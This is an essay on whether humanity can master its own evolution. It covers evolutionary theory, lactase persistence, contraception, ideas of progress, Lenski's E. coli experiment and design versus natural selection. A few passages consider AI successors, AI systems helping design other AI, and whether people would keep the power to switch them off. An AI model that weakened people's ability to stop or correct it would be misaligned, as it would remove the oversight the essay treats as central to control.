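# Whether humanity can direct its own evolution once AI helps design future minds

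## What it means to be master of one's own evolution

A species that was master of its own evolution would decide what kinds of beings came after it. No species has done this so far. Every living species, including humans, owes its present form largely to natural selection, which has no plan. Since the mid-nineteenth century, various writers have suggested that humans could take over the process, and a few have suggested that they were already doing so without noticing. Most of the older proposals concerned human heredity. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the question, because the minds that take our place may be machines, and other machines may have designed them.

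Asking whether humanity can direct its own evolution assumes that there is a "humanity" able to decide, when billions of parents, and a much smaller number of firms and governments, decide separately. It also assumes that successors who are not our children would still count as part of *our* evolution, and that people in control would do better than blind selection, which is far from obvious. These assumptions are hard to judge without a fairly exact idea of how evolution works and what controlling it would involve.

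### How things evolve

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) summarized Darwin's theory in three principles: the individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to share their parents' reproductive success or failure. While all three hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, proposed refinements but called this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. In a 1985 version, which the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, Lewontin named the conditions variation, heredity and differential fitness, and held that each is necessary and that together they are enough. Fitness here means how many copies or offspring a variant leaves relative to its rivals, not its worth.

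These principles do not require genes. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve just as well if offspring came to resemble their parents through culture. Scarcity is not required either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. The principles apply even without living cells. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put an RNA molecule into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a substance that slows copying. With that substance present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0, so starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The same theory would apply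 to computer programs if something copied them with variation and copied some more than others.

Natural selection changes a population when some heritable variants leave more copies than others without anyone choosing them. In breeding, or artificial selection, people decide which variants reproduce. If a dairy farmer lets only the sons of the cows that give the most milk sire calves, the herd will give more milk after some generations, although the farmer never made a new gene.

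Cultural evolution is change in what people learn from one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines technology very broadly as useful information that people can pass on through culture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) observes that it has tended to accumulate, so that each generation starts from a more advanced point than the last. Cheese is an example. Most humans lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, in early childhood. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* describes how turning milk into yogurt and cheese, which contain less lactose, lets lactose-intolerant adults get more food out of it without any change in their bodies.

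Deliberate design means making new variants on purpose, with foresight of their effects. For instance, in germ-line therapy a geneticist would alter an individual's whole genome so that the individual's children would inherit the change. *The Future of Man*, a Scientific American article from the late 2000s, raised the question of why people, who have directed the evolution of so many animals and plants, should not direct their own.

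### Four powers

Since each of Lewontin's conditions is necessary, each is also a place where someone could take hold of the process. Mastery of evolution would consist of four powers:

- making the variants, instead of waiting for accidents to supply them;
- choosing which variants to keep and multiply;
- fixing what they pass on to the next generation;
- stopping a change that is under way, or reversing one that has already happened.

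Mastery also requires the power to stop or reverse a change, which has no counterpart among Lewontin's conditions. People cannot always foresee the effects of a change, and if they cannot undo it, they lose control once they make a serious mistake.

Someone can have one of these powers without the others. A dairy farmer chooses which animals breed but is limited to the differences already in the herd, and a calf inherits its parents' bad genes along with the good ones. A doctor who altered a gene in an embryo would create a variant on purpose but couldn't control whether it spread, since that would depend on how many children the grown person had compared with everyone else. Parents and teachers have some control over the language and beliefs that children inherit, but much less over which of those beliefs the grandchildren will keep. A government could have only the power to stop, if it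 banned a technique that nobody in the country knew how to perform.

The level at which someone holds a power also matters. Lewontin mentions a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that crowds out the normal particle inside cells, although a mould that contains only the mutant kind dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among moulds works against it. Similarly, a family, a company or a country might firmly control its own line of successors while nobody controlled what all the lines did together.

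### Whether humanity has ever been master

Humans have changed the course of their own evolution. In the two best-known cases, they acted deliberately but did not intend to affect their evolution.

People used milk, for example, for thousands of years before many adults could digest it well. Adults with a trait called lactase persistence still make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the lactose in milk. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) combines about 6,900 animal fat residues from pottery at 554 sites with DNA from more than 1,700 prehistoric people. Herders in south-west Asia seem to have kept animals for milk from the ninth millennium BC, and milk use was widespread in Europe from the Neolithic period onwards. Yet most or all of the early farmers lacked the genetic variant for lactase persistence. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700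 to 4600 BC, and the variant did not become at all common until about 2000 BC.

The amount of milk people used explains the rise of the genetic variant for digesting it no better than an assumption of constant selection everywhere. This is weak support for the idea that the variant spread because milk was good food and people who could digest it left more children, since it should then have risen fastest where people used the most milk. In the UK Biobank, a health database of about half a million British people, some 92 percent of participants without the variant mainly use ordinary cow's milk, and they seem to come to little harm. The researchers suggest that lactose did its damage in bad times, because diarrhoea that merely annoys a well-fed person can kill a starving one, and infection makes it more dangerous. When they let selection vary with swings in population size, their proxy for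 famine, the genetic data were 689 times more probable than under constant selection. When they let it vary with settlement density, their proxy for disease, the data were 284 times more probable. Proxies cannot prove that hunger and infection caused the selection. But if the suggestion is roughly right, farmers chose to keep animals and drink milk without choosing the famine, crowding and disease that made the variant spread.

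The other case is contraception. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, notes that anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs, and that most people don't. People want sex, and many want to bring up children, but few strongly want descendants in the abstract. Birth control lets them have sex without having children. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium and expects that, if technology and society stopped changing, later generations would come to want children more directly or to dislike contraception. Culture might produce this change faster than genes. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman in a 1953 study.

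Contraception changes which traits affect family size. *Population decline* points out that a couple who could conceive easily may now have no children, while a couple who would struggle to conceive has three with medical help. People's wishes, their circumstances and the age at which they start trying for children matter more than they did. Each couple chooses only for its own family, and nobody is choosing among heritable variants, so the outcome is still natural selection.

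Some biologists have thought that modern life had ended human evolution. Steve Jones of University College London said so at a debate in Edinburgh in 2002, because almost everyone in rich countries now lives long enough to have children. The past, at least, shows no sign of a slowdown. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, examined DNA from 15,836 ancient people of Europe and the Near East. They found 479 places in the genome where, over the past ten thousand years, variants rose or fell more steadily than migration and chance would explain. The typical advantage was 0.86 percent. If that is the gain per generation, a variant needs about 270 generations, or some 7,500 years at 28 years each, to become ten times as common relative to its rival, which is too slow for anyone alive at the time to have noticed. A major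 genetic risk factor for coeliac disease spread much faster, rising from near zero to about 20 percent in 4,000 years, probably because it helped against some infection. The study covers only one region, and it did not confirm 20 of the 38 places that earlier studies had singled out, so the list may well change again.

Evidence of how people are evolving today comes from how many children they have. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) examined how family size among 409,629 British people related to 33 polygenic scores, each of which adds up many small genetic differences associated with a trait. People whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education and better health tended to have fewer children, though the pattern reversed among older parents. These results are a poor basis for forecasting human abilities. *'Dysgenic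 fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept* argues that a polygenic score may reflect what families pass on through upbringing and social position as well as through genes. Where the genes do not cause the trait, selection on them need not change it. The selection is also weak. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate that genetic differences account for only about 15 percent of the variation in fertility, and argues that the spread of birth control eventually reduced the scope for selection.

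Culture can push against natural selection, and more strongly. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* reports that among British and Dutch women born in the twentieth century, the genetic differences linked to an earlier first birth are also linked to having more children. This would be expected to make first births earlier, but they came four to five years later. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* concludes more generally that cultural, economic and social influences can override natural selection. This is a strong human influence over evolution, but nobody planned the later births as a way to direct the species' evolution.

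### From Butler to Huxley, and then AI

Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, read Darwin's *Origin of Species* and in June 1863 published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, under the name Cellarius. The letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than animals and plants. People selected machines for their usefulness, and this selection had led from the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century to the watch. Butler expected people to lose control of the machines they were breeding, and wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Humans would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans, domesticated and on the whole kindly treated. He offered the reassurance that machines would always need people in order to reproduce, but weakened it by adding that machinery already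 helped to make machinery and that people had every interest in taking this further.

Some of the letter is a joke, such as the prospect of a fertile union between two steam engines, but its ending contains a serious argument. Butler calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, humans are already slaves. He is using the power to stop as a test of mastery. By that test, people who make every variant and choose among them are still not masters of the process if they could not give it up.

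Almost a century later, the biologist Julian Huxley took a more cheerful view of the same position. In *Transhumanism*, a 1957 essay, he compared man to someone "suddenly appointed managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution". Nobody had asked man whether he wanted the job, and he could not refuse it, because he was determining the future direction of evolution whether he knew it or not. Huxley believed that evolution had made progress, and he thought man's job was to realize human possibilities as fully as he could. The essay proposes doing this mainly through education, a better social environment, training of the inner life and a policy on population growth. Huxley was also a eugenicist, meaning that he favoured improving populations by influencing who has children, which makes the essay's call for quality of people over mere quantity seem less innocent.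 Bernhardt-Radu, in *The eugenicist of UNESCO*, asks why he thought eugenics was the key to a more harmonious world.

Dairying and contraception support Huxley's claim that people alter the course of evolution without meaning to. But his comparison of humanity to a managing director overstates how much control the first dairy farmers had. A managing director can normally find out what the company is doing and give orders that are carried out, while the first dairy farmers could neither see how they were affecting evolution nor direct it.

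With AI, our successors need not be our biological descendants. A successor here is any later intelligence, biological or artificial, that takes over the place humans now hold. Lewontin's conditions could apply to artificial minds as they did to RNA in a test tube, though at a different pace. Bostrom points out that such minds could copy themselves almost instantly and that a copy needs no childhood, so their numbers might double in days or less. If a generation lasted three days, the 270 generations that took the ancient farmers 7,500 years would take a little over two years.

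In principle, people have more of the four powers over AI systems than they ever had over their own heredity. Developers deliberately make new versions, decide which to keep and what to carry over into the next one, and can switch a system off. This holds only while the developers are people, and AI systems already do some AI research. If one system invented the variants and another judged them, people might keep only the power to stop, and they would face Butler's question of whether anyone could still use it.

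## Whether natural selection leads to anything better

If natural selection reliably produced better beings when left alone, people would have little reason to take over from it, and Butler need not have worried about the power to stop. Many writers have believed it does. Life on Earth began with microbes and now includes whales, crows and humans, which looks a good deal like progress.

The word "progress" combines three claims: that some quantity, such as complexity or intelligence, has increased, that it increased because natural selection favoured it, and that having more of it is an improvement. A biologist could accept that brains have evolved to be larger in many animals, deny that selection generally favours large brains, and still consider larger brains an improvement.

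### Accounts of progress

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer published a law of progress two years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In the 1857 essay *Progress: Its Law and Cause*, he argued that whatever develops goes from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous, meaning from something uniform to something with many unlike parts. An egg becomes an animal with organs, and a tribe in which everyone hunts becomes a nation of bakers, judges and clerks. Complexity in this sense has certainly risen in many lineages, but Spencer did not think that natural selection had raised it. He held that variety keeps multiplying because every cause has more than one effect. Even after he coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, he relied heavily on the idea that animals inherit traits their parents acquired through use. He deliberately left human happiness out of the definition of progress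 in the 1857 essay, yet in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he treated the more evolved kinds of conduct as the better ones. The London Review of Books' *Nonzero* describes a Victorian picture in which evolution had culminated in humans, and humans in the Victorian Englishman. Spencer's law hardly supports that ranking, because having more unlike parts does not in itself make something better.

Julian Huxley wanted a definition of progress that did not assume humans were at the top. In *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), he defined it as a rise in the upper level of control over the environment and independence of it. A mammal, for example, makes its own heat and can keep hunting on a cold night, when a lizard slows down. Huxley's claim of progress covered only the most advanced forms of each period, because he thought most lineages specialize instead, and he regarded specialization as a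 blind alley. Selection plausibly explains many of the steps, since warm blood and good eyes are useful to the animals that have them. But the trend depends on how one measures independence. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, mentions microbes that flourish at 122°C and others that live in supersaturated brine, where no mammal could survive for long. Whether greater control over the environment is better also depends on how it is used.

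Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, proposed a much grander scheme. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that matter tends to arrange itself in more complex forms and that consciousness deepens as complexity rises. He believed that humans had wrapped the planet in a layer of thought, the noosphere, and that their minds would one day converge on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with God. Huxley admired the book and wrote an introduction to the English translation, while the biologist Peter Medawar wrote a famously savage review. Nervous systems have indeed become larger and more elaborate in several lines of animals. But Teilhard attributed the trend mainly to an inward energy that draws things towards complexity, which nobody knows how to measure, and his claim about value rests on where he thought the process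 would end, so readers who don't share his theology have no separate reason to accept it.

Richard Dawkins defended a far more modest kind of progress in *Human chauvinism* (1997), a review of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's book *Full House*. He argued that a lineage progresses when it becomes cumulatively better fitted to its own way of life. The clearest cause is an arms race. If faster cheetahs catch more food and leave more cubs, slow gazelles die sooner, so the next gazelles are faster, and slow cheetahs then go hungry. After many rounds, both animals are much better runners than their ancestors. The example assumes that selection causes the trend. The trend is real while the race lasts, but it can end when extra speed does more harm than good or when one side goes extinct.

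An arms race does not necessarily make anything better. Cheetahs and gazelles may both get faster without the cheetahs catching a larger share of the gazelles. Trees in a forest put much of their growth into trunks that lift their leaves above those of other trees, but if they had all stayed short, they would have received the same sunlight with less growth. By Dawkins's definition, a malaria parasite that gets better at evading the immune system has also progressed. He would accept this, because he was describing how well organisms are engineered, not whether the outcomes are good.

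In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry examined a few large events in which units that had reproduced on their own became parts of a new reproducing whole. Separately copied genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into complex ones, single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. The parts often came to do different jobs. These mergers are difficult to explain by selection because each had to be advantageous when it happened. The later evolution of complex animals cannot explain why cells first joined together. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry therefore looked for immediate advantages, and for whatever kept the parts from going back to competing with one another. They denied that any general law makes lineages more complex, and said that the record doesn't show one either. Their account explains how life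 reached new levels of organization, but it doesn't imply that life was bound to do so, and it leaves open whether a merger is good for the parts.

### A random walk away from a wall

Gould thought that the rise of complexity needed no such explanation. Life began about as simple as a living thing can be, a lower limit he called a "left wall". Lineages near the wall have room to change only by becoming more complex. Over time some will become much more complex, even if lineages farther from the wall evolve back towards simplicity just as readily. According to Kirkus Reviews, *Full House* also argues that bacteria were the most numerous and successful organisms at the start and still are, and that humans are an anomaly at the far end of the range of complexity.

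The journalist Robert Wright, an opponent of Gould's, recalls in Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002) that Gould had earlier been unwilling to concede even that complexity had tended to grow. Gould retreated somewhat in *Full House*, allowing that the most complex species may have become more complex and that average complexity may have risen too. He still refused to call this progress, on the grounds that the growth was random.

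A small calculation gives an idea of how much a wall can explain. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the minimum, 0, and each takes 100 steps. At every step a lineage moves up or down by one with equal probability, except that at 0 it can only go up. Its height after *n* steps has the same distribution as an ordinary random walker's distance from its starting point, because bouncing off 0 is equivalent to ignoring which side of the start the walker is on. For large *n*, the average distance is close to √(2*n*/π), which is about 8 for 100 steps.

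So the average has gone from 0 to 8, although only the wall favours going up. About 80 of the lineages would be back at 0 and half would be at 6 or lower, while the highest would probably have passed 30. A historian who followed only the highest lineage would see it climb and might well wonder what was pushing it. But the average grows slowly. After 10,000 steps, a hundred times as many, it would be only ten times as high, at about 80. If each lineage away from the wall went up 60 percent of the time instead of half, the average after 100 steps would be about 22, and hardly any lineage would be at 0.

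The biologist Daniel McShea distinguished these two cases in a 1994 paper. In a passive trend, lineages go up and down equally often, and the average rises because a lower boundary blocks further decreases. In a driven trend, increases outnumber decreases throughout the range. A rising minimum is one sign of a driven trend. The survival of bacteria fits a passive trend, but it does not rule out a drive that acts only on some groups, such as animals. Comparing descendants with their ancestors in groups far from the boundary is more informative. McShea did this in 1993 for the backbones of several groups of mammals, measuring complexity by the differences between vertebrae, and found no general tendency for it to increase.

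Other quantities do seem to have a drive behind them. In 1998 John Alroy reported that new species of North American fossil mammals were on average about 9 percent heavier than older species of the same genus. But a drive need not come from selection. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon later argued that, because copying is never perfect, the parts of an organism will tend to become different from one another unless something prevents it. Complexity, in the sense of differences among parts, would then rise even without selection.

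Gould's argument also shows less about causes than it seems to. In a passive trend, increases and decreases in complexity balance, but selection could still have caused every one of them. Predators may drive shellfish to evolve more elaborate armour, while a parasite elsewhere loses the eyes and gut it no longer needs. Selection would then explain why each lineage changed as it did, and the wall of minimum complexity would explain why the average rose. Gould's argument does rule out inferring a general preference for complexity from the overall trend, an inference that Spencer and Teilhard both needed.

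### Replaying the tape

Even a passive trend toward complexity might reliably produce intelligent animals on any planet with enough time. Gould denied this too. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, perhaps a million times, and wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again." He used the word contingency for the way outcomes depend on earlier events, and regretted that nobody could perform the experiment.

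In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day his laboratory dilutes each culture a hundredfold into fresh liquid, where the bacteria compete for a little glucose. Every 500 generations it freezes a sample, which can later be revived. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) reviewed the results after more than 65,000 generations. In many ways the populations had evolved in parallel. All twelve had much higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells than their ancestor, and beneficial mutations had often occurred in the same genes, though rarely at the same point in the DNA.

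One population, unlike the others, evolved the ability to eat citrate, which the liquid contains along with glucose. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traces the citrate to the 1940s, when Bernard Davis found that it helped penicillin kill bacteria in his cultures, and it stayed in the recipe. The liquid contains about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule, but *E. coli* normally cannot take up citrate when oxygen is present. In January 2003 Tim Cooper noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Cloudiness had always meant contamination before, so the laboratory discarded the culture and restarted it from the sample of generation 33,000. In April it went cloudy again, and this time tests showed that the flask was full of *E. coli* that could eat citrate.

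There were two plausible explanations for why this had taken so long. The change might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might have needed earlier mutations that had accumulated in this population by chance and were unrelated to citrate when they appeared. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations by restarting evolution from frozen samples of earlier generations. If the cause was one rare mutation, a restart from any generation should have had the same small chance of producing citrate eaters. If earlier mutations were needed, citrate eaters should have appeared more often in restarts from later generations.

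The bacteria's ability to eat citrate depended on their evolutionary history. Across thousands of replays from 16 points in the population's past, the ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Blount found no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, nor among 9 trillion descended from clones of the first 15,000 generations. The final step was a duplication that put a second copy of a silent gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. Earlier mutations had made that step more likely or more useful.

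Citrate use also evolved unevenly. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why the ability took so long to appear. They found that eating citrate would have been slightly useful to the ancestor, but any cell that managed it would have lost out to rivals that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements then made citrate use harmful for a time, until further mutations made it useful again. According to the science writer Carl Zimmer, citrate eaters made up 0.5 percent of the population at generation 31,500 and rose to 19 percent over the next thousand generations, then almost vanished before they took over.

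Another twenty years of the experiment have produced no second case. Minnich and Hovde (2025) acknowledge this in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, although they criticise the usual reading of the result. Other researchers have obtained *E. coli* that eat citrate by selecting intensely for that one ability over a long period. So the result depends on the conditions of Lenski's experiment as well as on the bacterium. Under those conditions, selection left a large supply of food unused for more than 30,000 generations in one population, and for more than 65,000 in the other eleven.

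Conway Morris, who has argued that something very like a human was bound to evolve, accepts the finding but denies that it matters much. Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes acquires the ability from other bacteria through loops of DNA called plasmids. He therefore considers the contingency "genuine, but of only parochial relevance", since he thinks that if one lineage doesn't exploit an opportunity, another will. His main evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Flight, for example, evolved at least twice and perhaps four times among the theropods, the dinosaurs from which birds descend.

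A long list of convergences cannot establish how common convergence is, because people collect the resemblances they notice and have no comparable list of traits that evolved only once. Blount criticizes Conway Morris's collection for this reason, and for not separating distant lineages that came to resemble each other from close relatives that changed in the same way because they started with similar genes. In a more systematic count in 2006, Geerat Vermeij found that 55 of 78 major innovations had evolved more than once and 23 apparently only once. Those 23 were on average much older, so some may also have evolved in other lineages whose traces have disappeared.

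Comparisons between islands have similarly mixed results. *Anolis* lizards on four Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved much the same body types for similar habitats. Day geckos on islands in the Indian Ocean have divided up their habitats differently, under what seem to be similar conditions. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. In their review, Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives and becomes less so as lineages accumulate separate histories. This gives both men some support. It does not settle whether a replay would produce anything like a human, since growing twelve flasks of bacteria in an unchanging environment is very different from replaying human evolution.

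Even if Conway Morris were entirely right that selection keeps producing the same solutions, that would not make evolution a force for good, because parasitic forms like the tapeworm's are among those solutions. One of his own examples is a single-celled parasite in the gut of marine worms that has come to look remarkably like a tapeworm, including the attachment structures and the segments that break off at the end.

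### Why fitter does not mean better

Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender and Julian Huxley's grandfather, thought the word "fittest" had misled people. In *Evolution and Ethics*, an 1893 lecture at Oxford, he said that the word sounds like "best", but that what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, selection would work just as well as it does in a rainforest, but the fittest plants might be lichens and the kind of microscopic algae that turn snow red.

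Huxley also thought that evolution was a poor guide to morality. Ruthlessness often helps in the struggle for existence, while moral conduct means restraining oneself and helping people who might otherwise perish, so a society improves by resisting the natural process. Huxley granted that sympathy and conscience evolved too, but pointed out that the impulses of the thief and the murderer had evolved just as much. Evolution may explain why people have both kinds of impulse, but it does not show which to follow. His grandson, who gave a lecture in the same series fifty years later, disagreed and hoped that the direction of evolution could serve as a guide to ethics.

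The philosopher G. E. Moore made a more general objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903), with Spencer as one of his targets. If "better" simply meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct was better would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Yet people can ask the question and disagree about the answer. Moore concluded that Spencer had moved from one idea to the other without an argument, and he noted that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those fittest to survive. Philosophers have since found weaknesses in this kind of reasoning. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though the two are identical. But such an identity needs evidence, and Spencer had none for equating "more evolved" with "better".

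Confusing "more evolved" with "better" has had consequences outside philosophy. The Independent's *Better than bacteria* describes how writers after Darwin, though not Darwin himself, went from calling humans "more highly evolved" to calling them superior, then ranked human races in the same way, and finally claimed that the races they ranked highest had a right to rule.

Moore's objection leaves one reasonable position, which is to judge value by a separate standard, such as happiness, and argue that selection happens to promote it. Spencer argued along these lines that animals that enjoyed what harmed them would have died out, so the survivors should enjoy what is good for them. This is partly right, since hungry animals like food. But selection can attach pleasure only to what helped ancestors leave offspring, and it produces pain for the same reason. It also works through many animals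 dying before they can breed. A female cod, for example, can lay millions of eggs, and in a stable population only two of her young, on average, live to breed. If the others can suffer at all, their suffering counts against the process, however well adapted the two survivors are.

Fitness is not even a good guide to lasting success. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage eventually drove a second to extinction, although it had been less fit early on. Robert Woods and colleagues replayed their evolution and found that the same lineage usually won, because it was more likely to produce large beneficial mutations later. A breeder who kept only the fittest bacteria early on would have discarded that lineage.

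### What a successful past can prove

Selection has still produced good things. Consciousness, friendship and music all came from a process that began with molecules copying themselves, which is an impressive record for anyone who values them. On what Bostrom calls the Panglossian view, this record is good evidence that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will keep leading in desirable directions. The name comes from Dr Pangloss, Voltaire's incurable optimist. Bostrom objects that past progress may have been luck, and that even if it was not, it may stop.

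To support the suspicion of luck, he asks the reader to suppose that life dies out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it begins, before intelligent beings evolve. The inhabitants of the remaining 0.1 percent would look back on an unbroken rise from simple cells to themselves, as would the inhabitants of a universe in which life nearly always succeeds. Neither group could tell from this history which case they were in. This is called an observation selection effect, because observers can only look back on a history that produced observers.

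Suppose that on one theory half of all planets with life produce observers, and on another only one in a thousand does. If an astronomer picked a planet with life at random and found observers on it, that would favour the first theory by 500 to 1. On Bostrom's reasoning, finding observers on one's own planet favours neither theory, because any observer would find the same. This selection effect also applies to survival. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* points out that every living person has an unbroken chain of ancestors going back to the earliest microbes, through at least five mass extinctions, although 99.9 percent of all species have died out. We can't infer from this that our descendants will be equally lucky.

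The effect removes a piece of evidence for optimism without adding any for pessimism, so it cannot show that the rise of intelligence was a fluke. It also applies only to events without which there would be no observers. It does not apply to Lenski's experiment, since people would have been there to read the results however the bacteria evolved. Nor does it apply to most of the improvements of the past few centuries, such as longer lives, because people with short lives can also ask questions about progress.

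Convergence provides evidence that partly avoids the filter, as Shulman and Bostrom discuss in a paper on whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that engineers could match it. Crows are clever, and their last common ancestor with humans lived over 300 million years ago. Human observers would exist even if every bird were stupid, so the intelligence of crows is evidence that the path from that ancestor to a fairly clever animal is not extraordinarily difficult. It is not evidence about the steps before that ancestor, because crows and humans share them. Those steps include the origin of life and of the complex cell, and some of them may have been very unlikely. Conway Morris himself accepts that, on current evidence, the mitochondria that power complex cells arose only once, though he suspects that traces of other origins may have been lost.

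How much of the objection remains also depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers hold that existing is a reason to favour theories that predict more observers. The optimistic theory in the example has 500 times as many inhabited planets, so this principle would restore the full 500 to 1 advantage that the selection effect had removed. Bostrom has argued against the principle, which has some strange consequences.

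Bostrom's other objection holds even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable. Intelligent life arose because intelligence, and perhaps consciousness and play, helped animals to leave offspring under the conditions of the time. If the conditions change, selection may favour something else, as it would favour Huxley's lichens in a colder world. Bostrom describes possible futures in which complexity and intelligence keep increasing while everything that people value disappears. He does not predict this, but he thinks the evidence supports agnosticism about where evolution would go on its own, which is much less reassuring than the confidence of Spencer or Teilhard.

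## How deliberate design differs from natural selection

Not knowing where natural selection would lead is no reason to take over from it unless people could do better. A designer has the advantage of knowing what a change is for. But natural selection has had more than three billion years and has produced immune systems and brains that nobody could build from scratch.

### Two ways of making a change

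Under natural selection, new variants come from mutation and from the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful. Crop breeders relied on the same sources of variation for thousands of years. Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute, describes the early work as something of a lottery, in which people crossed two promising plants and hoped for the best. By the mid-twentieth century, breeders were treating seeds with chemicals or radiation, which gave them more mutations to choose from, but they couldn't control which ones occurred. A genetic engineer, by contrast, can make a specific change or bring in a gene from a species that would never breed with the crop.

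The biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who makes do with whatever is available. An engineer works from a plan and gets tools and materials to suit it. Rothschild, who uses Jacob's metaphor in a review essay, points out that wheels are everywhere in human cultures but virtually unknown in nature. But much human invention is tinkering too. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* suggests that violins, medical cures and styles of high jumping may have come from trying things and keeping what worked. A violin maker who copies the best instrument of the last batch need not know why it sounds good. Designers use foresight when they predict how a thing will behave before making it, as when an engineer rejects a bridge on paper.

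Foresight helps most with changes whose early steps are harmful. Suppose a useful trait needs two mutations, each of which is harmful alone. Carriers of only one leave fewer offspring, so that mutation usually dies out before the other appears. If each mutation occurs once in 100 million births, a child with both new mutations would appear about once in 10 quadrillion births, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived. Harmful mutations can persist for generations, especially in small populations, so evolution does sometimes produce such a trait, but only by chance.

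A designer can make two changes at once, or tolerate a bad version for years. In 1975 Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a digital camera that took 23 seconds to record a 0.01-megapixel black-and-white picture. An animal that exchanged working eyes for something that slow and coarse would have starved. Engineers kept improving the digital camera because they could imagine a better one.

Design can also be much faster than natural selection. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on human enhancement, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. With a 10 percent advantage, it needs 92 generations. They describe the mutation as recessive, meaning it works only in people who inherit two copies, but their figures fit a mutation that helps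 in a single copy. A recessive mutation would at first benefit only about one person in 100 million, and with a 0.1 percent advantage it would take some ten million generations to spread as far.

In principle, designers could give a change to every child in a single generation. Learning whether it was safe would take longer, since nobody can fully test a change meant to prevent dementia at 80 until the first recipients are 80. Introducing a change that quickly would also spread any mistake in it, just as a faulty software update can reach a billion phones overnight.

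Natural selection and design also differ in what the next generation receives. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles their parent built at the forge. They get a random half of each parent's genes, so even an outstanding combination is broken up. A car company can put everything it learned from this year's model into next year's, keep the parts that worked well together, and copy an idea from a rival. Biology has exceptions, such as bacteria that pick up genes from other species, and people pass on what they have learned through culture. But a designer can decide which acquired improvements to carry forward.

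Finally, designers and breeders can judge success by any standard they like, not just fitness. They can even choose one that makes reproduction impossible without help. Seedless grapes, for example, would die out if growers stopped taking cuttings. The standard can also be a bad one. Breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces produced pugs, many of which have trouble breathing.

### Evolution as a master engineer

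Many people who distrust genetic engineering think of evolution as a master engineer. In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics described the human body and mind as delicately balanced after eons of evolution, and warned that ill-considered attempts to improve them would almost certainly endanger them. The philosopher Allen Buchanan calls this sort of picture a "rosy pre-Darwinian view", as quoted in a New Atlantis post critical of him.

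Powell and Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, compare ordinary evolution, which modifies genes unintentionally, with intentional genetic modification. They argue that ordinary evolution works under constraints that severely limit how well it can serve human well-being, and that intentional modification can remove those constraints. Locke (2020), in *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing*, counts a dozen deficiencies of evolution in their argument. Two that Locke considers significant are that organisms have many badly designed features and that evolution favours survival over the best possible result.

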